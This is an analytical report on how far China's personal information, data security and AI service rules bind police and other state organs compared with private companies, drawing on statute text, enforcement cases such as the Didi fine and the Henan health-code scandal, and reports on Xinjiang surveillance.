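# Do China's data and AI laws restrain state surveillance or only private firms?

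## Does China's privacy law bind the state on paper?

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's general data protection statute. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's yearly sessions, passed it in August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists it as one of three basic laws in the field, alongside the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, whose first revision took effect in January 2026, and the Data Security Law of 2021. Regulators have since added narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, facial recognition and public cameras.

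The government that wrote these rules also runs a very large surveillance apparatus, which raises the question of whether they restrain officials or only companies. A rule can cover a police bureau even if nobody outside the police can enforce it. The wording of the laws establishes whom they cover and, for the most part, who can enforce them, but only case records can show whom they have been enforced against.

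In China, the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations under those laws. Ministries and agencies issue departmental measures, which may not contradict the laws or regulations. The two most important agencies here are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of data, online content and AI services, and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police. The Chinese Communist Party directs all of these bodies.

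In EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China*, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, explains that Chinese laws usually set principles and leave the detail to regulators. This approach failed for data protection. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security competed for authority over it, and none of their general draft regulations took effect. By 2018 the leadership had handed the work to the legislature, which later passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL).

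### What the law asks of state organs

Creemers and Graham Webster translated the statute for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), nearly every duty falls on the "handler", meaning any organisation or individual that decides why and how to use personal information. Under Article 33, the law applies to state organs, except where a short special section sets a different rule for them. State organs include ministries, local governments, police, courts, legislatures and the procuratorates, which prosecute crimes and supervise whether other state bodies obey the law. Article 37 extends the same treatment to outside organisations that manage public affairs under legal authority. Apart from statistics and archives, which Article 72 leaves to separate rules, the law's coverage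 of the state is close to complete.

Article 34 sets the main limit. A state organ that handles personal information to carry out the duties the law assigns to it must act within the powers and follow the procedures set by laws or administrative regulations. It may not go beyond what those duties require. The general principles also apply, including the requirements to have a clear purpose and to collect as little information as possible (Article 6).

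State agencies usually don't need consent to handle personal information. Article 13 lists seven grounds for handling it. Consent is one, but an agency can rely instead on the ground that the handling is necessary for its statutory duties. This is not unique to China. Tax offices everywhere hold returns without asking taxpayers' permission, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar ground for public tasks.

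Notice is the protection citizens have left, but its exceptions are loose. Article 35 requires state organs to tell people what they collect, unless a law or administrative regulation requires confidentiality or makes notice unnecessary (Article 18), or notice would "impede" the organ's duties. No article requires the organ to get outside approval before deciding that notice would impede its duties. The same exceptions limit the Article 45 right to see and copy one's own records, so a person may be unable to find out that the police keep a file on them or to get a copy of it.

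An earlier draft, released in October 2020, was a little stricter. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, analysed it in DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021). The draft required state organs to notify people and obtain their consent, subject to similar exceptions. It also barred state organs from passing personal information to anyone, including other state organs, without consent or legal authorisation. The adopted law's special section on state organs includes neither the consent requirement nor the restriction on transfers. Article 23 generally requires a handler to get separate consent before giving personal information to another handler, but Article 13 waives consent where the handling is necessary to perform statutory duties.

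The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 published *What does China's new data protection law mean for users' privacy?* within days of the law's passage, calling the exceptions overbroad and vague. Its reading was, if anything, too generous to the law, since it described officials as having to obtain consent, while the adopted Article 35 mentions only notice. ARTICLE 19 also criticised Article 26, which requires image-collection and identity-recognition equipment in public places to be necessary for public security and clearly signed, and bars other uses of the images without separate consent. This rules out much commercial use but very little police use, because police work is itself for public security. Signs also give people no way to opt out when cameras are everywhere.

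### Who can make a state organ comply

The PIPL has separate articles for punishing violations in general and for correcting state organs that neglect their duties.

| | Company (Article 66) | State organ (Article 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The CAC or another regulator, at provincial level or above in grave cases | The organ's superior, or a regulator |
| Order | Correct the breach; suspend or end the app's service | Correct the breach |
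| Fine on the body | Up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue in grave cases | None |
| Other losses | Unlawful income; business licences | None |
| Responsible individuals | Fines of 10,000 to 1 million yuan; possible ban from senior posts | Sanctions "according to the law" |

Who supervises state organs matters more than the absence of a fine. A fine on a ministry moves public money from one budget to another, and the GDPR lets each EU member state exempt its public bodies from fines. Article 60 gives the CAC a coordinating role and makes each department of the State Council responsible within its own field, which for policing appears to mean the MPS. The law creates no independent data protection authority, a gap that *Personal Data, Global Effects* (Lee, 2021) criticised in the draft. Article 68 allows an outside regulator such as the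 CAC to order a state organ to correct a breach, but the regulator would have to enforce that order against a body of equal or greater power.

Courts could in principle make up for this. Under Article 50, a person may sue a handler that rejects their request. Article 69 makes handlers pay for the harm they cause unless they can prove they were not at fault. Article 70 allows procuratorates, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations designated by the CAC to sue when an infringement affects many people. All three articles apply to "handlers", and their wording does not exclude state organs, which are handlers.

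Anyone who wants to sue the state over personal information first faces a procedural obstacle. Chinese courts classify suits by official lists of causes of action, with one list for civil disputes between private parties and another for administrative suits against government. Horsley pointed out that in December 2020 the country's top court put disputes over privacy and personal information on the civil list but not the administrative one, which made it uncertain whether judges would hear them against an agency. Courts cannot hear administrative suits about defence or foreign policy, and they avoid those about national security. Horsley also doubted that an individual had any formal remedy against a legislature or a court. Even if a judge heard a claim against a police bureau under Article 50, Article 45 would still subordinate the claimant's right of access to the bureau's duties.

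Article 70 is the more promising route against government because procuratorates can sue in their own right, without needing a citizen who has the courage and money to do so. In December 2020, Beijing's Party committee and city government endorsed using such cases, known as public interest litigation, to protect personal information against administrative organs as well as private parties. But Article 70 limits plaintiffs to state bodies and organizations designated by law or the CAC, so a privacy group without that designation cannot bring a case under it.

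### The powers that other laws supply

Article 34 limits each state organ to the powers it has under other statutes, so how much it restrains the state depends on those statutes. They give police and intelligence services broad powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work (Article 7), and lets intelligence agencies ask them for the help they need (Article 14). Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, organisations and individuals must cooperate when police or state security officers collect data for national security or criminal investigation. The officers must first go through strict approval procedures, but the approval comes from within the state, and the law does not require a court's permission.

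The Cybersecurity Law supports the same conclusion. NIAID, a US health institute that tracks foreign research rules, provides a machine translation of the amended text as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). Network operators must give police and state security organs technical support and assistance (Article 30). They must also keep network logs for at least six months and require real identities from users of services such as telephone lines and messaging, which makes these records available to police. The law does place one real restriction on officials. Under Article 32, the CAC and other departments may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. This limits how regulators use information from their inspections but does not change the Article 30 duty to help investigators.

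When the police ask a messaging company for a user's records, the company has a statutory obligation to help, so under Article 13 of the PIPL it doesn't need the user's consent. If another law requires secrecy, Article 18 excuses the company from telling the user. The police satisfy Article 34 as long as the request falls within their powers and goes no further than the case requires, and they can skip notice if notifying the user would impede the investigation. The PIPL gives the company no procedure for contesting the request. Under Article 41, however, the company may not give foreign police data stored in China without approval from the Chinese authorities.

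New laws can also add to the police's statutory duties. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law allows police to punish minor offences outside the criminal courts with up to 15 days' detention (20 for several offences). A revision in force since 1 January 2026 added around 30 offences to the previous 152, according to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2025). Police have a duty to investigate each new offence, which gives them another purpose for which they can handle personal information without consent.

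The same revision set off an argument over police collection of biometric data. The MPS was the principal drafter, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*. The first draft, from 2023, would have let the head of a police case-handling department approve the collection of portraits, fingerprints and other biometric information. Previously, this had required documents from a police authority at county level or above. Six administrative law professors objected in a June 2024 interview, published in English in The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers*. They argued that the provision violated the PIPL, which permits the handling of sensitive information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and under strict protection. They also considered it disproportionate,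 because petty offenders would face more intrusion than criminal suspects do.

The professors wanted police to get a court warrant where necessary. One of them, Shen Kui of Peking University, had proposed court approval the year before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China seeks to expand police power to collect biological information*. The second draft, released the day after the interview, addressed one of their points by requiring consent before police could collect a victim's information or samples. The Standing Committee did not adopt the final version until June 2025.

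In this episode, Chinese scholars could publicly cite the PIPL against a police bill, which they could not have done before 2021. But the Standing Committee passes both the PIPL and policing statutes, and they have the same rank. If it writes a broad power to collect data into a policing statute, the police have the legal authority that Article 34 requires.

### One face, two cameras

Two sets of rules from 2025 apply when a woman walks past a police camera on a main street and then enters a shop that has its own camera. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued measures on facial recognition, in force since 1 June, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). The State Council issued regulations on public cameras,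 which rank higher and have been in force since 1 April. They appear in ReConnect China's *Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025).

The shop may have a camera only if it has a security duty for the premises and public security requires the camera. If it breaks that rule, the police order it to correct the violation and delete the footage. If it refuses, they confiscate the equipment and fine it up to 20,000 yuan (Article 26 of the regulations). To recognise the woman as a returning customer, the shop must tell her the purpose, the method and how long it will keep her data, and obtain her separate consent. Her face data must stay on the device unless she separately agrees to its transmission or another law provides otherwise. Once the shop stores 100,000 people's face data, it must file its purposes, rules and safeguards with the CAC's provincial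 office. If it violates its data protection duties, the PIPL's penalties apply, including fines.

Under Article 7 of the camera regulations, governments at county level and above plan the cameras on main roads, squares, bridges and tunnels, have their departments build them, and pay for them from the public budget. The cameras must be necessary for public security and carry signs. No article caps the number of cameras or requires an outside body to approve them. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days. After that, they must delete it once it has served its purpose, unless another law or regulation sets a different period.

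The facial recognition measures contain no general exemption for the police, and read literally they cover a police system that picks a person out of a crowd. But several of their rules have exceptions. The consent rules apply only where a handler relies on consent, which the police need not do. Other laws and administrative regulations can override the duties to notify people and to keep face data on the device. The measures also encourage anyone who checks identities by face to use channels such as the national population database, so that fewer companies hold copies of face data. This is sensible protection against leaks, but it also routes more of the checking through the state.

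The only outright exemption is for research and development and for training algorithms. CSET's introduction to the translation describes it as a loophole for apparently unrestricted use. That goes a little far, because departmental measures cannot suspend a statute and the PIPL has no research exemption. A company that trains a model on customers' faces still needs a lawful ground under Article 13 and separate consent to the use of biometric data under Article 29. It is exempt only from the measures' additional duties, such as on-device storage and filing with the CAC.

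The same state organ can easily obtain both images of the woman. Article 20 of the camera regulations allows state organs to view and retrieve footage for law enforcement, emergencies and other statutory duties. They must follow the powers and procedures set by laws and administrative regulations, and may go no further than those duties require. The wording closely follows Article 34 of the PIPL. Article 20 covers the shop's footage as well as the street camera's, because Article 9, which exempts ordinary premises from several obligations, does not exempt them from Article 20.

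Finally, suppose an officer looks her up out of private curiosity, which is plainly a breach. The police inspect how everyone builds and uses public cameras (Article 24) and supervise their own staff internally (Article 25), though anyone has the right to report an abuse. Under Article 32, a higher-level police body or another competent department orders correction and disciplines those responsible, and a serious case can lead to prosecution. The article provides neither a fine on the police bureau nor compensation for her. For compensation, she would have to rely on Article 69 of the PIPL and face the procedural difficulties of suing an agency. The strongest protection in either text is a ban on cameras in places like hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms, which has no exception for official duties.

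### How specialists read the text

Most commentators think the law mainly addresses companies. Creemers argues that, unlike the GDPR, the PIPL does not create a general right to privacy enforceable against all actors, and that the Chinese legal order has no meaningful notion of a fundamental right on which to base one. State bodies therefore have wide discretion as long as they pursue their statutory aims. Lee reached a similar view of the draft, finding privacy "pursued mainly against private sector risks" and no clear boundaries once officials invoke national security. In *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond*, Wang, Chang and Chen (2025) find only "limited limitations upon the public sector". ARTICLE 19 expects the law to do nothing meaningful about abuses by the security services, including the forced collection of biometric data from Uyghurs.

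Horsley concedes much of this. She called the draft's application to state organs "largely aspirational" and noted that even ordinary suits against government departments seldom succeed. But she was focusing on the benefit offices, licensing bureaus and credit registries where most official data handling happens, not on police or intelligence agencies. In those offices, other rules already restricted disclosure and gave people a right to correct their records, and prosecutors had brought criminal cases against staff who sold personal data. A general statute gives these separate duties a common legal basis.

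The adopted wording gives her some support. Article 34 requires agencies to act under powers that come from laws or administrative regulations, and when Horsley wrote, much of what Chinese agencies did with data had no basis in either. Policy documents governed the sharing of files between departments and most of the social credit system, the patchwork of official records and blacklists on whether people and firms meet their obligations. On a strict reading, an agency with only a policy document behind it must stop or wait for the State Council or the legislature to give it the authority. This seldom affects the police, because the legislature has already given them their powers by statute.

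## Have the rules been enforced against state bodies?

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. It also fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each, the most the PIPL allows for an individual. According to a CAC official's account, translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022), Didi had collected 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data and nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, and had stored almost 58 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text.

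Three weeks earlier, an anonymous seller on a hacking forum had offered data from what looked like a far worse breach. According to Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens’ personal data* (2022), the seller wanted ten bitcoin, then about $200,000, for records on a billion people, supposedly from a Shanghai police server. A free sample of 750,000 entries contained names, addresses, national identity numbers and reports people had filed with the police.

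Hong Kong Free Press' *Hacker claims to have stolen 1 billion Chinese citizens data* (2022) reported that the news agency AFP and cybersecurity experts had authenticated part of the sample of records. Two reporters phoned dozens of people listed in it, and nine picked up and confirmed their entries, according to a post that Global Voices reproduced. Nobody has verified the figure of a billion, and one of the experts, Robert Potter, doubted it.

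The hacker may not have needed much skill. *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*, a commentary by Hmaidi and Arcesati for the Berlin think tank MERICS, reports that the database required no login and ran on software from 2017. It cites LeakIX, a service that looks for exposed servers, which found that the database had been open for more than a year. Hashtags about the leak drew millions of views on the social network Weibo before censors blocked them, according to Cyber Daily's *Shanghai police hack censored in China* (2022), which cites the Financial Times.

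The authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak at the time. No published penalty against the Shanghai police is known. Article 68 of the PIPL made their superiors or a regulator responsible for correcting them, and either could have disciplined someone without announcing it. In *Authoritarian Privacy*, a 2024 study of why China protects privacy, the Georgetown law professor Mark Jia lists the leak among the country's data scandals but mentions no sanction.

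The Didi fine was not purely privacy enforcement either. It followed from a cybersecurity review that began in July 2021, reportedly after the company ignored official warnings to delay its New York listing. The CAC kept its national security findings secret. It also counted violations back to June 2015, more than six years before the PIPL took effect, although it described them as continuing. Jia thinks the CAC overstated privacy as a reason for the fine but did not invent it. Even so, the regulator investigated Didi for a year, published a count of its violations and named the executives responsible.

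### What procuratorates ask of government departments

Court records are one place to look for less famous cases. In August 2023 Jia searched China's national judgment database for the PIPL by name and found 165 entries. He counts 83 as criminal, 50 as civil, three as concerning enforcement and one as administrative. That leaves 28 entries unaccounted for, and a few of them could also be administrative.

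Jia calls the sample unrepresentative. Chinese courts don't publish every judgment, and if a court refuses to accept a complaint against an agency, there may be no judgment to publish. The law was also less than two years old at the time. Still, the search found 83 criminal entries and identified only one suit against government, which is consistent with the procedural obstacles Horsley described.

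Procuratorates have been much more active. Their public interest cases on personal information multiplied both before and after the PIPL took effect. The figures up to 2022 come from a state news report that Jia cites, and the latest come from China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026).

| Period | Personal information cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 147 | 12 |
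| 2020 | 750 | 63 |
| 2021 | 2,276 | 190 |
| January–September 2022 | 5,188 | 576 |
| January–November 2025 | 4,086 | 371 |

If the two sources count cases the same way, the monthly rate in 2025 was about a third below its 2022 level. Part of this drop may reflect a general decline. 单 (2026) reports in the procuratorate's own newspaper that public interest cases of all kinds fell by 10.4% in 2025. Lawsuits against government departments rose by 2.7% that year.

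None of these figures separates cases against companies from cases against government. China Daily's *Public interest litigation grows steadily, top procuratorate says* (2026) reports that 91.7% of all public interest litigation in the first eleven months of 2025 was administrative. That share should not be applied to personal information cases, which made up only about 3% of the total. Administrative cases also don't all restrain the state, because many are brought to get a department to be tougher on somebody else.

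Public interest cases against government departments also rarely reach court. Prosecutors who find a problem first send the responsible department a written suggestion, and they normally sue only if it fails to act. China Daily's *Public interest litigation plays prominent role in China's governance* (2025) reports more than 120,000 administrative cases in 2025 up to late December, but only about 1,100 lawsuits against departments, or less than 1%. According to Xinhua's *China mulls refining scope, procedures for procuratorial public-interest litigation* (2026), prosecutors have issued more than 868,000 suggestions since 2015, with a "rectification response rate" of 98.5%. This could equally mean that departments take the threat of a lawsuit seriously or that prosecutors mostly ask for things departments are willing to do.

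The published cases give some idea of what prosecutors ask for. In April 2021, four months before the PIPL passed, the Supreme People's Procuratorate released eleven model public interest cases on personal information. Jia found that more than half were directed at government departments and that every department complied. Most of these cases concerned poor supervision. In Zhejiang, prosecutors urged a market regulator to investigate two companies that had obtained pregnant women's details from hospitals. In Jiangsu, they told an education bureau to watch tutoring firms more closely after a leak.

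A few cases did concern the government's own handling of data. A county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi posted a list of machinery subsidies online that included the identity numbers, addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts of more than a thousand farmers. It removed the details after the procuratorate intervened. This helped the farmers but did not reduce the bureau's power to collect their data. Prosecutors in Zhenjiang published a similar case about a government website that failed to remove identifying details from its disclosures. Jia concludes that state organs commonly get into trouble over privacy by publishing information accidentally.

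Enforcement went further in a more recent case. Between July 2021 and March 2025, doctors and ambulance workers in Shanghai's Minhang district sold the details of recently deceased people and their families to funeral businesses. The case involved more than 800 sets of data, China Daily reports. Hospital doctors could use shared keys to log in to the disease control system and read death reports from across the city. In July 2025 the district procuratorate sent a recommendation to the local health commission, which penalised the hospital, fined and suspended doctors, and tightened access to the system. Unnecessary personal data was also removed from ambulance screens. The procuratorate thus changed how a public database works, in the same city where the police had apparently left theirs open. But the commission was the supervisor, and China Daily reports no penalty against it.

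Procuratorates select and publish these cases to advertise their work and guide other prosecutors, so the cases can't show how often a department resists or how many complaints lead to no action. The selection does indicate their priorities. The batch released in January 2026 included cases on parking systems, facial recognition in housing compounds, fake job advertisements, doxing and ticket scalpers. None of the procuratorate cases that Jia or China Daily describe targets a police bureau's surveillance.

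Xinhua's *China adopts law on procuratorial public-interest litigation, effective 2027* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee adopted a dedicated statute on 6 November 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. *公益司法保护迎来专门法 守护你我利益* (刘 and 孙, 2026), also from Xinhua, lists the fields in which prosecutors may bring cases against government: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, telecom fraud, cultural heritage "and so on". The list doesn't mention personal information, though "and so on" leaves room for it. Article 70 of the PIPL already gives procuratorates a basis for suing any handler of personal information.

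### Phone searches and health codes

The best evidence that Chinese institutions can restrain police access to personal data is a 2018 decision by the Legislative Affairs Commission, which checks lower-level rules for the Standing Committee. Four provinces had let traffic police examine or copy the communication records of drivers involved in a crash to see whether they had been on the phone, and the Commission objected. NPC Observer's *Recording & Review Pt. 5* (2019) reconstructs the decision, which became public only through a newspaper report in March 2019.

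The commission relied on Article 40 of the constitution, which protects the privacy of correspondence. Police and procuratorates may examine correspondence only for national security or criminal investigation, and only under procedures set by law. Most collisions are neither security matters nor crimes. The commission also read "law" in this article to mean a national statute, so a province could not create its own exception. On this reading, the State Council could not authorise such searches either.

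The commission had taken a similar position before. In 2003 a court in Hunan demanded a customer's call log from a branch of China Mobile and fined the company when it refused. The company asked the provincial legislature whether the court had this power. The legislature thought it did not, because Article 40 doesn't mention courts, and the commission agreed. But the commission's replies to such questions are not generally binding, so a phone company that refuses a court's demand still risks a fine.

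Compliance with the decision was partial. Inner Mongolia dropped its provision in May 2019 and Gansu followed in April 2020. The commission seems to have overlooked nearly identical provisions in Jiangxi and Heilongjiang, which were still in force in February 2024, according to NPC Observer. The decision also did not affect searches that a national statute permits. Under rules in force since July 2024, state security officers can inspect someone's devices on the spot in an emergency with the approval of a municipal-level superior and without involving a judge, Chinascope reports. The legal scholar Lu Chengyuan called this a blatant violation of privacy, but a national statute, the Counter-Espionage Law, gives state security officers the power to inspect electronic devices.

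The second example, which concerns punishment, began in June 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand deposits that the banks had frozen. Their Covid health codes turned red. People needed the code, a phone pass, to enter public places, and red meant infection or close contact with an infected person. City investigators found that officials had turned 1,317 customers' codes red, including those of 871 people who were outside the province.

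China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names the five people punished, four of them officials. Feng Xianbin, who ran the relevant department of the city's epidemic command centre, lost his Party and government posts. Zhang Linlin, his deputy there, was demoted, and the other three received demerits. The punishments came within about a week of the start of the investigation.

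Using health codes to keep bank customers away from a protest clearly breached Article 34 of the PIPL, which limits state organs' handling of personal data to what their statutory duties require, because it had nothing to do with disease control. Yet the investigators cited Henan's health code rules, Party discipline and the law on disciplining public officials. China Daily mentions no data protection law and no compensation. Article 68 of the PIPL would also have led to sanctions on the individuals, so the outcome may have been similar, but the case set no precedent for using the PIPL against an agency.

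The punishments may not have stopped the practice. On 8 July, depositors from several provinces found their codes red again, and some turned green within minutes of a call to the city's hotline. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) draws on interviews with nine of them, one of whom said that about 400 people had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade. The Party's *People's Daily* published a commentary calling for severe punishment of whoever was responsible.

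### Facial recognition in court

People who object to face scanning have had some success against businesses. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that required visitors to scan their faces at the gate. He won compensation and an order to delete his facial data, though the court rejected some of his other demands. Jia reports that the *People's Daily* website celebrated the verdict as proof that people can "bravely say 'no' to facial recognition".

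Guo sued as a customer, arguing that the park had broken its contract with him and violated his consumer rights. Neither argument works against a police camera, since a pedestrian has no contract with the police. He also sued two years before the PIPL took effect. His case shows that a court would hold a business to its terms, but not how it would treat a claim against an agency that can cite a statutory duty.

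Courts have since continued along the same lines. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued sixteen provisions on civil cases about facial recognition, one of which requires courts to support residents who ask for a way into their building that doesn't use facial recognition. After the PIPL took effect, a court in Zhejiang ruled against an estate agency that had collected face data without consent, and suggested that the local market regulator investigate. The regulator fined the agency and made surprise inspections of similar businesses.

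By contrast, courts have rejected claims over personal information handled for a public purpose. In one case from Jia's database searches, a Beijing resident sued the local residents' committee for infringing their personal information. Such committees are formally self-governing, but they carry out many tasks for the government, including pandemic controls. In April 2023 the Beijing High People's Court refused to reopen the case. It reasoned that the Civil Code imposes no liability for handling personal information to safeguard the public interest, and that the PIPL did not apply to events before it took effect. A Shandong court refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's information because pandemic rules did not allow it.

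Most privacy laws have something like a public interest defence. The important question is whether a court considers if the particular use of data was necessary and proportionate, and Jia's brief account of the Beijing ruling does not indicate that the court applied this test. Jia concludes that core state interests "invariably" prevail over individual rights, but two pandemic cases are weak evidence for such a strong claim, particularly as neither defendant was a state organ in the ordinary sense. Still, if a residents' committee can rely on the public interest, a police bureau presumably can too.

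Complaining outside court sometimes works better. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote to her neighbourhood committee when it planned to require face scans at the entrance to her housing compound, and the committee made the scans optional. She also protested against a plan to use facial recognition in the Beijing subway. She wrote that her main worry was abuse by public authorities rather than by companies.

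### Political and ethnic surveillance

The leaked Shanghai files suggest one kind of abuse she might have had in mind. Radio Free Asia's *Shanghai data breach exposes suppression of 'white-hat' security research in China* found that the files included cases of fraud, theft and domestic violence, but also two people who had posted or reposted tweets about China's leaders. Neither knew that their details had leaked.

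Surveillance is most intense in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used to send data to a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and flagged lawful behaviour for investigation, including using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. In 2023 the organisation reported that police in Urumqi, the regional capital, had searched more than a million phones in 2017 and 2018 for files on a watch list that included ordinary religious material. At around the same time as those searches, the Legislative Affairs Commission was objecting to traffic police in Gansu and Inner Mongolia reading call records.

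Those searches predate the PIPL, so the law could not have governed them, but surveillance has continued since 2021. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives much of its funding from governments, described AI tools at every stage of Chinese criminal justice, from camera networks and predictive policing to software that assists prosecutors and judges and monitors prisoners. It also reported work on Uyghur and Tibetan language models that could help the authorities monitor what people say in those languages. In 2022, however, Hmaidi and Arcesati had judged predictive policing to be still in its infancy, because 76% of people in the Shanghai sample had no ethnicity recorded and dates came in three different formats. Poor data may limit such systems, but it also makes them more likely to flag the wrong person.

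The Chinese government rejects the accusations about Xinjiang. It says its measures there are lawful counter-terrorism and target no ethnic group, and it points out that other countries also use cameras and databases to fight crime. That comparison doesn't address the finding that police treated prayer apps and electricity bills as grounds for suspicion.

No one is known to have brought a case against these systems under the PIPL or any other Chinese data law. A Uyghur who wanted to bring one would need a court willing to hear a claim against the police on a matter the state classes as national security. Otherwise, a procuratorate would have to bring the case, but procuratorates also prosecute the people these systems flag.

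## Do the AI rules protect users or control information?

The police systems in Xinjiang fall outside all three of China's main AI rules. The CAC drafted these rules and issued them jointly with other ministries. They cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), synthetic media, which the rules call "deep synthesis" (January 2023), and generative AI (August 2023). Each applies to services offered to users or the public, so none covers software that a police bureau uses to rank suspects for its own officers.

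### Which services the rules cover

The first rule, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), covers "the use of algorithmic recommendation technology to provide Internet information services". Software on an internal police network that sends patrols to likely crime spots is not an internet service in any ordinary sense, although it could fit the "dispatching and decision-making" category of algorithms in Article 2, and the officers could be called its users.

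The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) have almost the same scope clause: "the application of deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services". Predictive policing falls outside this scope because it neither generates media nor serves people online. Article 6 does cover some state conduct. It forbids "any organization or individual" from using these services to spread prohibited information and forbids users from spreading fake news, which on paper would include a propaganda office that published a faked video.

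The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public". Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The list of exempt organisations doesn't name state organs, but they hardly need the exemption, because their internal use isn't a service to the public. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese officials have used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to help look for missing people. The measures did not apply to that use if it was internal.

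None of the three rules exempts the state by name, so a city government that offers residents a chatbot appears to have the same duties as a company. But most such services are commercial, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, classes the algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions as applying mainly to the private sector. The PIPL is still more relevant to police software, because its article on automated decisions covers every handler.

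### Two aims in the same rules

The table sorts the main articles by what they do, with article numbers in brackets.

| Rule | Protects users | Controls information | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Switching off personalisation (17); delivery workers' pay and rest (20); no unreasonable price discrimination (21); complaints (22) | "Mainstream" values (6, 11); news licensing (13); filing and security assessment (24, 27) | Labels, removal of unlawful content (9); no fake accounts or rigged rankings (14) |
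| Deep synthesis | Complaints (12); consent before editing a face or voice (14) | Real-name checks (9); review of prompts and outputs (10); rumour control (11); filing and assessment (19, 20) | No fake news or harm to others' rights (6); labels (16–18) |
| Generative AI | No discrimination, respect for privacy (4); confidentiality of prompts (11); complaints (15, 18) | "Core socialist values" (4); reporting illegal content (14); filing and assessment (17) | Training data (7); labels (12) |

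Companies must register an algorithm with the CAC (known as filing) only if their service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". The test is therefore political influence rather than risks such as injury or financial loss.

Some of the user protections are weaker than they seem. A face-swapping app only has to prompt its user to get consent from the person whose face it alters; it does not have to obtain that consent itself. The draft algorithm provisions barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped that clause.

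Article 14 of the algorithm provisions bars platforms from hiding information, rigging search rankings or controlling trending topics to influence public opinion. This protects people from paid placement and from companies that bury criticism of themselves. But Article 11 requires the same platforms to set up manual intervention and fill their front pages and trending lists with content that fits "mainstream value orientations", which means they must steer opinion for the state.

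Article 11 of the generative AI measures bars chatbot companies from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping records that identify users. Under Article 14, if a company finds someone using its service for illegal activities, it must keep the records and report to the authorities. Chinese law treats some political speech as a crime, so the measures protect a user's prompts from advertisers far better than from the police.

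The penalties don't clearly favour either protecting users or controlling information. Under the algorithm provisions, a company that refuses to let users turn off recommendations faces the same fine as one that refuses to file its algorithm. That fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, far below the PIPL's maximum. Regulators must rely on other laws to punish breaches of the articles on mainstream values, delivery workers and price discrimination. For a large platform, an order to suspend updates is a more serious threat than the fine.

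### What changed in the generative AI rules

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final text, published that July, was much milder.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
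|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services able to sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Identity | Users must give their real identities | No such article |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from their prompts and usage | No such ban, but no unnecessary data collection |
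| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, with no deadline |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warning, suspension, fine of up to 100,000 yuan | Warning or suspension |

Singer and Sheehan attribute much of this to lobbying. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, quietly pressed for similar ones. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, signed the final version directly after the CAC. Chinese leaders worried about a weak economy and about falling behind American companies.

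The draft's accuracy rule was nearly impossible to meet because language models make things up. Dropping the real-name article mattered less, since the deep synthesis provisions still require identity checks before a user can publish. Dropping the ban on profiling served industry but hurt users. The list of forbidden political content, such as subversion and separatism, barely changed. The final text also added a power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

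### How the rules came about

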